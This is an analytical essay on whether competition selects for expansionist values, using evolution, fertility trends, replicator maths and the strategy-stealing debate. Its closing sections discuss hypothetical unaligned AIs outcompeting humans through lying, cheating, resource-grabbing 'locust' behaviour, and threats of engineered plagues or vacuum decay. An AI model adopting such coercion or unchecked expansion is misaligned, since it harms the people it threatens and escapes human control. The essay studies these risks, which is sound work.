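# Does Competition Favour Expansionist Values? Selection on Values in Evolution, Markets and Populations of AI Agents

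## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Selection on values occurs when some ultimate aims become more common than others because the agents who hold them grow, multiply or gain wealth faster. Many writers on the long-run future argue that, under competition, this selection favours expansionist values, which put growth, copying or acquiring resources ahead of other uses of what an agent has. They expect agents with these values to come to dominate both agents who care about other things and agents with cautious values, who limit their own growth because of risk, moral scruples, harm to others or a wish to reflect first. The argument draws on evolutionary biology and economics, and is usually applied to space colonisation and populations of artificial intelligences.

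Suppose two groups of settlers start out with equal numbers, skill and land. Members of one group want above all to found new settlements, while members of the other want to live well where they are and will found a settlement only once they are satisfied that it does no harm. What share of the people and the land will each group hold after a thousand years, or a million? In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) asked a similar question about interstellar colonists, some inclined to strip their surroundings as fast as possible and others to disturb them as little as they can. He concluded that the eventual mix depends on how strongly the colonists coordinate their behaviour.

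The general worry dates back to at least June 1863, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler proposed that usefulness to people selects among machines as natural selection does among plants and animals, and predicted that the machines would end up supreme. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled the frontier of a colonisation wave, where only the fastest colonists remain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked what such competition might eliminate, including consciousness and leisure. In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk entitled *Can Goodness Compete?*. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) returns to the fear that AIs able to copy themselves very quickly would compete until they were living at bare subsistence and had lost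 everything people value.

### When selection occurs

Biologists have a short test for whether selection is at work. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the make-up of the population changes. The conditions do not require genes. Lewontin pointed out that inheritance could be cultural, and that the "individuals" could be molecules, populations or whole species.

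They do not mention scarcity either. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria, one dividing faster than the other, in more broth than they can use. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) described a similar case in which every individual splits into two, type A every day and type B every second day. Starting from one of each, ten days produce 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B, so A makes up 97 per cent of the population even though B has also grown and has lost nothing to A. Likewise, one of the two groups of settlers can end up with almost everything without ever meeting the other.

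Godfrey-Smith also corrected the third condition. A trait has to pass from parent to offspring, but fitness itself does not. If tall people have more children in one generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many children people have. The copying can be imperfect, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the earlier generation. Godfrey-Smith also set aside the division between natural and artificial selection, since choice and preference play a part in many ordinary cases of "natural" selection. These looser conditions allow selection to apply to values, which are passed on imperfectly and often through somebody's decision.

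There is some evidence that people inherit values genetically, but it is limited. Twin studies have found that values and personality share genetic variance. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) showed that a genetic score for neuroticism, which adds up the effects of many gene variants, was related to people's values across the whole range of a standard psychological model. Because the score measures a disposition to only one personality trait, the result links genes to values but doesn't establish how much of the difference in values between people genes explain.

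Bostrom also gives a cultural example. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, oppose all birth control and see a large family as a divine blessing. According to figures he cites, the average Hutterite woman has nine children, which is why the sect has grown. He contrasts them with the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters choose not to have children. A movement like this can still last, but only if it keeps recruiting people born to parents outside it.

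Firms pass on their aims through charters, owners and the people they hire, and other things being equal, a firm that reinvests its profits outgrows one that pays them out. Software comes closest to perfect heredity. Bostrom considered "uploads", human minds running as computer emulations. Their copies would be identical to the original and need no childhood, and their population might double in days or less. But error-correcting codes can hold copying mistakes close to zero, and selection cannot act on a population of exact copies because it contains no variation. Bostrom doubted that exact copying would stop change, since minds that learn, enhance themselves or exchange parts may develop in unforeseen ways.

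### Labour, values and valued things

The claim about values is easy to confuse with a more familiar claim about work. Carlsmith separates them with the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Different people can fill these three roles, but in most present-day jobs the worker comes close to filling all of them, because workers labour largely for their own welfare.

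Carlsmith expects that once AI can do practically all human work, biological humans will in the long run be wildly uncompetitive at almost every kind of labour, and thinks many people have yet to face this. Yet human values might still have a great deal of influence, even if human labour had lost all its value. For example, AI assistants could earn money and fend off rivals on behalf of their owners, who could then spend the proceeds as they like. Carlsmith finds this scenario strange, and it assumes that people can reliably get AI systems to pursue their aims.

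Butler's letter describes the reverse case. His machines depend on people to feed them, repair them and assemble their successors, so people always have work. People may even live better than before, as well-kept domestic animals, but they lose their supremacy. Forecasts of mass unemployment or full employment are therefore poor evidence about selection on values, because they don't show whose aims determine how resources are used.

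Competition can also transform a way of life without selecting on ultimate aims. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the spread of agriculture as an evolutionary outcome, meaning one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. Farming drew more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change. But farming could have spread this way even if farmers wanted growth no more than foragers did, because it was enough that farming produced more food from the same land. Foragers who adopted it could have kept many of their old aims.

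### Extinction and a shrinking share

A group can be "outcompeted" by dying out or by shrinking only as a share of the whole. Bostrom drew this distinction for what he called eudaemonic agents, those who keep consciousness, leisure and other things worth having even when these bring no competitive advantage. Rivals might gradually take over their resources until the eudaemonic agents have none left and become extinct. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of total wealth falls towards zero. Type B in Godfrey-Smith's example declines only in this second way.

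Bostrom would still consider this milder fate a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. The strength of this objection depends on where the growth comes from. If the expansionists just reach a fixed stock of resources first, everyone else loses whatever they take. If they create wealth, other agents' holdings can grow even as their share falls. For example, eudaemonic agents who go from owning half of 100 units to one per cent of 10,000 have doubled what they own. Bostrom allows for this, and notes that non-sentient robots with property could in theory leave eudaemonic agents better off. He is less confident that a shrinking minority could keep protecting its property from increasingly powerful rivals. If it couldn't, its declining share would only be a stage on the way to extinction.

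### The grabby values selection thesis

Jim Buhler gave the claim its current name, the grabby values selection thesis, in his essay series *What values will control the Future?* (2023). The thesis is that some values are more conducive to expansion than others, and that, all else equal, we should expect those values to be over-represented among the civilisations or AI systems that control the most. For example, an agent that values spreading for its own sake will probably colonise more, or more efficiently, than one that regards its own presence in space as pollution.

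Buhler describes selection both within civilisations, where the agents whose values best suit survival, copying and expansion outcompete their neighbours, and between civilisations, where those with the grabbiest values end up with more territory. Buhler expects selection within civilisations to matter far more, because it has more room to operate, unless value lock-in comes early. Under lock-in, the values that steer a civilisation are fixed and selection no longer acts on them. If this happens before grabby values have spread, selection can act only between civilisations.

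The two contests can favour different traits. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles suppress the normal ones inside the cell, but a fungus with only abnormal particles dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the abnormal ones, selection among fungi opposes them, and the result is a stable mixture. Similarly, a civilisation whose most expansionist members prosper at home might do badly against other civilisations.

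Buhler calls the thesis trivially true. Its premises are that values differ in how far they favour expansion and that agents who favour it more will expand more, and few people would dispute either. But "conducive to expansion" can refer either to whatever values in fact lead to the most expansion or to a desire for expansion. An argument by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, which Hanson quoted in 1998, shows why the difference matters. They held that territorial, aggressive civilisations do not long survive the invention of apocalyptic weapons, so only peaceable ones last long enough to settle the galaxy. If they are right, Buhler's thesis holds on the first reading, with peaceable values as the winners. On the second reading, it holds only under its "all else equal" clause, and all else is not equal because the desire for expansion comes with a tendency to self-destruction.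 The thesis is close to a tautology on the first reading, but it needs evidence on the second, which is the one people usually find alarming.

Buhler leaves the strength of the effect open. Advanced AI might make selection within a civilisation unusually fast and intense, and agents under heavy competitive pressure may not be free, as many people are today, to value almost anything. But agents who care about something else entirely have good reason to colonise first, so as not to fall behind, and pursue their own aims later. If most of them do so, they will expand at similar speeds, and selection will do little to favour some values over others.

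### What the strong claim requires

The weak version of the claim is that expansionist values have an edge when all else is equal. The strong version is that this edge is reliable, large and fast enough to decide which values prevail. A reliable edge does not reverse from one environment to another. A large edge is one that luck, better technology or a richer starting position cannot easily outweigh, and a fast enough edge takes effect before values become fixed. Hanson (1998) was unusually open about what such an argument has to assume: colonists whose values are diverse or changeable, colonies free to act on those values, and a process that continues until selection dominates the frontier. Four questions follow, and a firm "no" to any of them defeats the strong claim.

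*The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a 2016 review, describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which the outcome depends much more on how preferences are passed on than on which preference is most common at first. In the model, 80 per cent of people start with a preference for small families. If children faithfully adopt their parents' preferences, the preference for large families inevitably takes over. Low fertility survives in the long run only if new lifestyles that promote small families keep appearing at a high rate.

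Inherited values must also change behaviour. They may not if agents with other aims can copy whatever an expansionist does and use the gains differently later. The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values can do this.

Whether the behaviour raises growth is a separate question, on which the literature contains opposite predictions. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis, whom Hanson also quoted, argued that the distances between stars limit growth, that only civilisations which replace material goals with non-material ones will survive those limits, and that the galaxy will therefore fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Hanson regarded such views as astronomers' intuitive social theory and wanted formal economics instead. But Papagiannis also relied on natural selection. The disagreement is about the environment, and in particular about whether pursuing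 growth gets a civilisation to the next star or destroys it first.

Finally, the process has to run for long enough. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, which gives selection many generations to act. Settlement by very long voyages involves few generations and might lead to different strategies. Assadi similarly notes that technology has recently changed so quickly that practices suited to one level of it have not had time to spread through the world before the next level arrived. If technological progress slowed down, they would have more time to spread. The number of generations needed depends on how large the growth advantage is and whether it lasts.

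## How a growth advantage becomes dominance, and how long it takes

Suppose type A grows at a constant rate a per year and type B at a slower constant rate b, and let p be A's share of the two together. That share changes at the rate

dp/dt = (a − b) × p × (1 − p)

This is the replicator equation for two types. The product p(1 − p) is small when either type is rare, so A's share rises slowly at first, fastest around 50 per cent, and slowly again as it nears 100 per cent. Only the difference between the growth rates matters, so A gains on B just as quickly when A shrinks by 1 per cent a year and B by 2 per cent as when A grows by 3 per cent and B by 2 per cent.

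The solution is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of A to B:

p(t) / (1 − p(t)) = [p(0) / (1 − p(0))] × e^((a − b)t)

Over a time t, the odds grow by a factor of e^(gt), where g is the growth gap and e is about 2.718. A type that starts at 1 per cent has odds of 1 to 99. To reach half, it needs odds of 1 to 1, so its odds must grow by a factor of 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.595, so if A grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than B, it takes 4.595 / 0.001, or about 4,595 years, to get from 1 per cent to half. Getting from half to 99 per cent takes the same number of years.

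| Growth gap per year | Years from 1 in 100 to half | Years from 1 in a million to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 45,951 | 138,155 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 4,595 | 13,816 |
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 1,382 |
| 10 percentage points | 46 | 138 |

A group that starts out ten thousand times rarer takes only three times as long to become dominant, whereas a growth gap ten times smaller makes the wait ten times as long. If the two groups of settlers began with equal numbers and their growth rates differed by 0.1 percentage points, the keener colonisers would make up 73 per cent of the total after a thousand years. After a million years, the other group's share would be negligible.

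The same equation gives very different times for software. If copies of a program double every month, they grow at a continuous rate of about 0.693 per month. If a rival grows 10 per cent more slowly, the gap is 0.0693 per month, and the faster program's share rises from 1 per cent to half in about 66 months, or 66 doublings. The same proportional advantage takes the same number of doublings at any speed, so a human population that doubled every 50 years would need about 3,300 years.

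The growth advantage also has to last. Yearly gaps in growth rate add up in the exponent, so a century at plus 1 percentage point followed by a century at minus 1 returns the odds to where they began. A takeover that needs 4,595 years therefore requires an environment that favours the same value, on average, over that whole period.

### Limits to growth

Sixty-six doublings turn one copy into nearly 10^20, more than any computer could hold. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed, while an unconstrained population can grow exponentially. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, so he expects freely copying minds to drive income down to near subsistence unless society limits their reproduction.

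Scarcity does not by itself stop selection. If crowding raises everyone's death rate by the same amount, the gap between the types' growth rates stays the same, and A keeps replacing B while the total population stays constant. But if both types stop copying once the space is full, the gap falls to zero and their shares stop changing. For example, if one copy of the faster program and 99 of its rival start on hardware with room for a billion, the hardware fills up after about 26 months, when the faster program still occupies less than 6 per cent of it. Whether it gains more after that depends on whether anyone deletes old copies and on which program fills the gaps.

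### Children who leave, and the part played by chance

Parents do not always pass on their values. Suppose people who hold some value have 20 per cent more children than everyone else, but 10 per cent of those children abandon it and nobody else adopts it. For every child that other parents have, they raise 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 children who keep the value, so it spreads while it is rare. If 20 per cent of the children abandon it, the figure is 0.96 and the value dies out. A rare value with a reproductive advantage s and a loss m per generation spreads if (1 + s)(1 − m) > 1. When s and m are small, this means roughly that the advantage must exceed the loss.

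Even a value that passes this test may not take over, because the children who leave keep adding to the rest of the population. In the example where a tenth leave, the value stops spreading at 40 per cent of the population. Faithful copying makes a large difference, which is one reason digital agents might behave differently from families.

Chance matters most when a value has few holders. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a single carrier of a new trait with a small advantage s founds a lasting line with probability of about 2s. With a 1 per cent advantage, the trait disappears 98 times in 100, usually within a few generations, because its first carriers happen to leave no descendants. A hundred independent carriers would raise its chance of survival to about 87 per cent.

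Chance also dominates when the whole population is small. In a population that stays at twelve, a newcomer with no advantage has a 1 in 12 chance, about 8 per cent, that its descendants will eventually replace all the others. A 1 per cent advantage raises this only to about 9 per cent. A slight edge in growth is therefore a poor guide to who will win when the competitors are a dozen states or firms rather than billions of organisms.

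### Birth rates and the spread of values

Present-day humans seem to be a counterexample to this mechanism. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because people's desires evolved in conditions unlike today's and no longer maximise reproduction. If technology and society stopped changing, he would expect selection to catch up. People might come to want descendants for their own sake or develop an aversion to contraception. *The Future of Humanity* adds that they might also become less inclined to spend many years in education.

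Society has kept changing, and birth rates have fallen as the world has grown richer. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that the world average has fallen from about five births per woman in 1950 to a little above two, and that two-thirds of people live in countries where it is below two. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives the latest official estimate as 2.25. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick conclude in *Terra Incognita* (2026) that humanity is probably already below replacement, the rate at which each generation just replaces the last. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports that they put global replacement nearer 2.20 than the usual 2.1, because mortality is higher in poor countries. They expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around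 2056, whereas the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Fertility has shown little sign of recovering so far. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, quotes Geruso and Spears's count of 24 countries where the average number of children women had over their lifetimes fell below 1.9. The average did not return to 2.1 for any later generation in any of these countries. Even when Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost unobtainable, births rose only briefly, and the number of children women had over their lifetimes did not change.

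Wealth alone does not explain the decline in birth rates. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find the recent fall concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They conjecture that the cause is modern life in general, in which large organisations and formal credentials make it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They also expect richer and better-educated people to have more children than poorer people in the same country. That would be a second reversal, since wealth went with larger families before birth rates fell and has since gone with smaller ones, at least among women. A value that brought both wealth and more children in 1750 may have brought wealth but fewer children in 1990, in which case its growth gap changed sign in less than three centuries.

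The decline is less puzzling if conversion counts as growth. Values that favour small families can spread among neighbours, classmates and colleagues within a single generation. Religion in the United States shows how large the effect of conversion can be. Religious Americans have more children than others, yet the share of Americans who report being religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019. In the replicator equation, this fall corresponds to a growth gap of about 1.8 percentage points a year in favour of the non-religious. *America's Growing Religious-Secular Fertility Divide*, from the Institute for Family Studies, estimates that religious Americans would need about 2.4 children each to make up for the losses.

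### The Amish and the Hutterites

Some groups do have large families and lose few members. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Their numbers double about every 20 years. Families have five or more children on average, at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults, and very few outsiders convert. At 85 per cent retention, a couple with five children adds 4.25 future members, just over twice the two needed for replacement. With families of that size, retention could fall to roughly 40 per cent before growth stopped.

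The Amish have grown by about 3.1 per cent a year since 2017. At that rate, they would match a population that stayed at 340 million, roughly that of the United States, in about 215 years. This calculation assumes that a group of farmers and craftsmen could grow 800-fold without running short of land, changing its way of life or losing a larger share of its young people, so few people would treat it as a forecast. The wider economy also affects the Amish. *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) reported that their fertility has changed much as that of the US population has, even though their norms and use of contraception stayed roughly constant.

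A group can also grow while losing many members. Bostrom notes that the Hutterites have expanded despite high defection rates. But his figure for their family size goes back to research published in 1953, so it is weak evidence about Hutterite families today.

### Is a rebound inevitable?

The argument that high fertility must eventually win does not depend on closed religious communities. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) starts from twin and family studies in which genes account for 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in family size in modern societies. In earlier populations the figure was near zero, probably because selection had already removed most of the relevant variation. Contraception and new ways of life then allowed other genetic differences to affect family size, such as those in how much people want children.

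UN forecasters had assumed that once a country's fertility has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics. The average child comes from a family with more children than the average woman has, because big families contribute more children. Under the equation, fertility rises each generation by this difference multiplied by the heritability, which they set at 0.3. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes the difference exactly one child at any level of fertility. In their model, fertility in low-fertility countries therefore rises by 0.3 children every thirty years.

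The result is a world fertility rate of 2.21 at the end of the century instead of 1.82, and a population of 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Europe's rate reaches 2.46. But the model sets no limit on the upward push in fertility, and the world rate has already fallen to about where Collins and Page expected it to be in 2100. They acknowledge that their projection leaves out plausible cultural shocks, such as new low-fertility lifestyles. Their supporting evidence from Denmark is also weaker than it looks. Danes with four or more siblings made up 8.8 per cent of those born in 1968–69 and had 15.1 per cent of the cohort's children by the end of 1994. The cohort was then only in its mid-twenties, so some of the difference may come from people from large families having children earlier.

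Arenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that in the model, fertility always rises in countries that have completed the transition to low birth rates, whereas it has mostly fallen in them for half a century. They also point out that "high-fertility" is a relative term. In 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, women born later had fewer children by the age of 30. When they divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and type of settlement, fertility was falling in every group. If the most fertile group drops below replacement, its share of the world's population can grow while the total shrinks.

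Their second objection is that some children of high-fertility parents grow up to have low fertility. In their example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and low-fertility women have 0.33. 80 per cent of the first group's daughters also have high fertility, and 25 per cent of the second group's daughters switch to it. The population shrinks, even though daughters closely resemble their mothers and high-fertility women have more than enough children to replace themselves.

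This refutes the inference from inherited fertility to population growth, but not the claim about selection. If we carry the example's figures forward, the population settles into a decline of about 1.3 per cent per generation, with the high-fertility type making up about three-quarters of the population. That share matters more than the decline for the question of which values prevail. The example supports a moderate version of the thesis, in which the values that favour reproduction become the most common but never the only ones.

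How far departures can hold selection back depends on what parents pass on. A daughter who leaves the Amish gives up their rules but keeps her parents' genes. If large families came from a genetic disposition, leavers would carry it into the wider population, where it could keep spreading. Arenberg and colleagues accept that fixed rates of switching do not fit standard models of genetic inheritance, but the population still declines in a version of their model with two sexes and variable rates. A genetic disposition can also lose its effect when circumstances change, and Collins and Page report that the heritability of fertility in Denmark shifted noticeably within a few decades.

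### Hanson's dream time

In a 2009 essay, *This Is the Dream Time*, Hanson argued that wealth has recently grown faster than population, which lets people hold beliefs and follow habits that would have seriously harmed their ancestors. He expected competition to return later generations to subsistence incomes and better-adapted behaviour.

Hanson's more recent writing, on his blog Overcoming Bias, is about what he calls cultural drift. He argues that war was the main force selecting among cultures in the farming era, and that capitalism has been the main one since. Where both are weak and the pressure to conform is high, he thinks norms drift into forms that serve a society badly, and he gives low fertility as one result. As in the population of twelve, change is largely a matter of chance when there are few distinct cultures and weak selection among them. Hanson therefore fears a lack of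 selection, whereas Bostrom fears what renewed selection would do to the things people value. Hanson proposes extending capitalism to more of life, for example by having investors pay parents to raise profitable children.

"Weak selection" describes competition between whole cultures fairly well, but competition between families less well. If Collins and Page are right, genes affect family size more now than they did before birth rates fell, so selection on them has become stronger. In the Overcoming Bias post *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson doubts that selection will reverse the fall in fertility, because it did not do so during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome. One of the heritability paper's two authors replied in the comments that anyone who predicts a permanent decline must explain how culture can keep offsetting an effect that accumulates with each generation. The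 stream of new lifestyles in the model by Kolk and colleagues would be one explanation, but nobody knows whether that stream will last.

Hanson takes seriously the possibility that the Amish, or the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), will replace today's majority. He expects this to reset culture to a healthier state, which would then drift again unless the new majority were better at limiting change or at maintaining variety and selection. Such a replacement would also be an odd victory for expansionist values, because growth for its own sake is not among the reasons Elizabethtown College gives for new Amish settlements. Those reasons include affordable farmland, rural isolation, nearness to relatives and a way out of church disputes.

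## Whether selection reaches values or only behaviour

Values affect selection only through what agents do. The most direct challenge to the grabby values thesis is therefore Buhler's point that agents with other aims also have good reason to expand first. If all agents grow at the same rate, each aim keeps its initial share, however fierce the competition.

### Expanding first and choosing later

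The argument rests on instrumental convergence, an idea Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Almost any ultimate aim gives an intelligent agent reasons to keep existing, prevent its aims from changing, improve its abilities and acquire resources. For example, a monastery and a casino both need land and money. But these reasons can be stronger for some aims than for others. Someone who wants to preserve one particular forest needs only enough resources to guard it, whereas someone who wants as many forests as possible can always use more land. Instrumental convergence alone therefore doesn't rule out selection against modest aims.

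Rivals narrow this difference, because a guardian who fears that a neighbour may one day be strong enough to cut down the forest might claim the surrounding land first. Buhler calls this the convergent preemptive colonisation argument, and cites a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman in which colonists who want to fill space with happy lives travel almost as fast as colonists who want only to spread. Buhler takes the argument seriously but considers it "far from unassailable".

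In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano supposes that humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with theirs, controls the other 1 per cent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can do as well as the AI does, then by symmetry the humans should expect to end up with 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future. The strategy-stealing assumption is that this condition holds, because for any strategy the AI could use, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible" influence, which they can decide how to use later. If the AI makes money by trading, for example, the humans can trade in the same way and keep the profits.

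The name comes from a proof in game theory. In a game where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

Some strategies work only for large groups. Favouring people who share one's values works better the more such people there are, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the reverse. Christiano thinks the assumption is not quite true but close enough to use as a default, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not learn how to give AI systems the aims they intend. If smart AIs always ended up aiming to make paperclips, for example, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

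The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that there was not yet good reason to treat the assumption as a default. People make mistakes, and an AI that defers to its owner's mistakes will do worse than a rival with no such owner. People may also fail to understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that the owner's instructions could be very broad. For example, the owner could tell the AI to make money and keep the owner in control of the proceeds, rather than tell it to start a car company.

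### Costs that recur and costs that do not

Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and both earn 5 per cent a year, compounded continuously. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its return on things it values, such as music or charity, so its wealth grows at 4.5 per cent. Its share of their combined wealth falls from half to 1 per cent in about 920 years (ln 99 / 0.005). If it postpones the spending, the difference in growth disappears. The table compares these two policies with some others.

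| What the second agent does | Share after 100 years | Share after 920 years |
|---|---|---|
| Spends a tenth of its return every year | 38% | 1% |
| Spends a tenth of its return for 100 years, then reinvests everything | 38% | 38% |
| Stands still for 20 years to reflect, then reinvests everything | 27% | 27% |
| Gives away a tenth of its wealth at the start, then reinvests everything | 47% | 47% |
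| Reinvests everything throughout | 50% | 50% |

Even a small cost eventually reduces the agent's share to almost nothing if it recurs every year, whereas a one-time cost lowers the share but doesn't keep reducing it. A recurring cost takes full effect only after a lot of growth. In this example, the reinvesting agent's wealth doubles 66 times in 920 years, and limits on resources would probably interrupt that growth long before then.

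The distinction matters for one of Christiano's exceptions, that people care about much besides the long-run future. If an AI with 1 per cent of the world devotes everything to long-run influence and the humans devote only a tenth, he expects the AI to end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. He regards this as a one-time gain, which the majority might even take back by taxing savers. The gain is indeed one-time if the humans set aside a tenth of their wealth and reinvest all the returns on it. But if they consume nine-tenths of their returns every year, their wealth grows at 0.5 per cent a year against the AI's 5 per cent, and the AI's share rises from 1 per cent to half in about 102 years. Dai objected that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value.

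### What postponement requires

An agent has to foresee the competition before it can decide to postpone what it wants. In the example of the two groups of settlers, those who want to live well where they are would have to realise, while land was still plentiful, that founding villages, as their neighbours did, would eventually determine who owned the continent. They would then have to found villages they did not want.

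They would also need much self-control. An agent that reinvests everything for 920 years gets nothing it values during that time. Among mortal humans, some thirty generations would have to work for people they will never meet. Some aims cannot be postponed. If Bostrom's eudaemonic agents want to go on being conscious and leisured, they cannot switch off consciousness for the duration of the race without giving up what they want to preserve. They would also have to trust something else to switch it back on.

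The postponed aim could also be lost before anyone acts on it. While it has no effect on behaviour, selection neither removes nor preserves it. If 1 per cent of successors in each generation lose the aim and nobody regains it, 37 per cent still have it after 100 generations and only about 1 per cent after 460. Descendants without the aim would keep expanding out of habit, no longer for any further purpose. Digital agents could avoid much of this loss.

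Agents that postpone spending on their aims also need a point at which they can start. Suppose two agents have reinvested everything for centuries, and one then starts to spend its whole return. Its wealth stops growing while its rival's still grows at 5 per cent, so its share falls from half to 1 per cent in 92 years. If the prospect of that loss keeps both from stopping, their different aims never affect how they use their resources. The problem disappears once nothing is left to claim and owners can hold what they have, because neither agent can then grow at the other's expense. The argument for postponement is therefore more convincing for a race with a finite prize and secure property afterwards than for an economy that keeps growing indefinitely.

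### Rivals that cannot be copied

The clearest counterexample in Carlsmith's talk is what he calls a locust, an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose colonists who reach a new galaxy could burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. A locust would do so, but even an AI that wanted only paperclips would not, because it wants the galaxy's matter for paperclips. The locust's rivals must either fall behind or copy it and have nothing left at the end.

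The size of this problem depends partly on physics, such as whether burning more resources increases speed and whether newcomers can seize territory from those who hold it. Carlsmith says he is not an expert on either question. It also depends on where locusts would come from, since hardly anyone today wants to consume galaxies for no further purpose. When a questioner suggested that the first ones would be only half-locusts, Carlsmith replied that there would still be a gradient. An agent that comes to value growth a little more for its own sake may gain a small advantage, so a population could move towards locust values without anyone designing a locust. This gradient exists only where wanting growth more leads to faster growth, so it disappears among agents who already reinvest everything.

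Moral rules such as honesty create a different difficulty, because an agent has to follow them during the race and can't postpone them as it can postpone enjoying its wealth. A paperclip maximiser that is willing to lie, cheat and steal has options that a scrupulous rival lacks. Carlsmith points out that the strategy-stealing assumption comes from a broadly consequentialist tradition, which judges acts by their results. In that tradition, it is natural to imagine competitors who all behave alike and differ only in what they do with their winnings. How much honesty disadvantages an agent in practice depends on how often cheats get caught and lose their partners.

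Side effects raise the same problem. If the most productive society were a tyranny, or the most productive workers suffered, agents who refused to copy these arrangements because they objected to the tyranny or suffering would fall behind. Carlsmith considers a hundred years of history too small a sample of the possible political systems to justify the comfort people often take from the success of liberal democracies.

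Agents who care about humans also have something fragile to protect. In Christiano's example, an AI that cares only about paperclips could gain an edge by threatening to release an engineered plague or destroy ecosystems that people need. The routine cost of keeping people safe should matter less over time, because protecting a fixed number of people takes a shrinking share of a growing economy. Growth does less to reduce the problem of threats, since what a hostage-taker can demand depends on how much the guardians care about the hostages. But Christiano notes that machines rely on complex infrastructure, which could be a greater liability than human fragility.

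A small group can also threaten everyone at once. Christiano imagines a world in which 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy everything unless they receive half. The other 99 per cent cannot copy this threat, because they want the world to survive. A comment on Carlsmith's talk suggests that such a threat could use vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that an agent with few resources might be able to start and nobody could stop. Threats like this favour agents who are indifferent to destruction, who are not necessarily the ones who most want to expand.

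Agents that don't care what their successors value may gain an advantage because they don't use resources to prevent value drift. Carlsmith includes this on his list, but it would be an odd way for a value system to win. The agents' descendants would multiply without inheriting any particular aim, so Lewontin's condition of heredity would fail for every value except, perhaps, the indifference itself. The advantage would also be small if exact copying takes few resources.

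Persuasion is another strategy that not everyone can copy, because its success depends on the message. People might accept a simple ideology, such as Christiano's example of making the universe as complex as possible, more easily than a subtle set of values. Persuasion can also work against an AI that aims to do whatever its owner wants, since a rival need only change the owner's mind. But persuasive values need not be expansionist. In the United States, conversion has recently favoured secular people, who have fewer children.

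Reflection takes time, and some agents will skip it. Carlsmith describes agents who would be appalled by the suffering their strategy causes if they thought about it, but who never do. In the table, a pause of 20 years cuts the reflective agent's share from 50 to 27 per cent. If both agents were programs that doubled every month, a pause of one year would cut its share to 1 part in 4,097. Flexible influence is meant to solve this problem by letting an agent gather resources now and think afterwards. This works for questions such as what to build in a distant galaxy, but not for irreversible decisions the agent must make while competing, such as whether to make a binding threat.

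Carlsmith concedes that such a list is somewhat "cheat-sy", because for any handicap that good agents have, he can imagine a competitor without it. Real competitors may have handicaps too, and even an agent with terrible aims might follow strict rules or have vulnerable dependants. Competitors also cannot all be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. The list is therefore a good argument that some possible value system would outcompete good values, but a weaker argument that any such system will appear. Carlsmith finds some hope in this, though he still worries that pursuing good ends competitively would require great ruthlessness.

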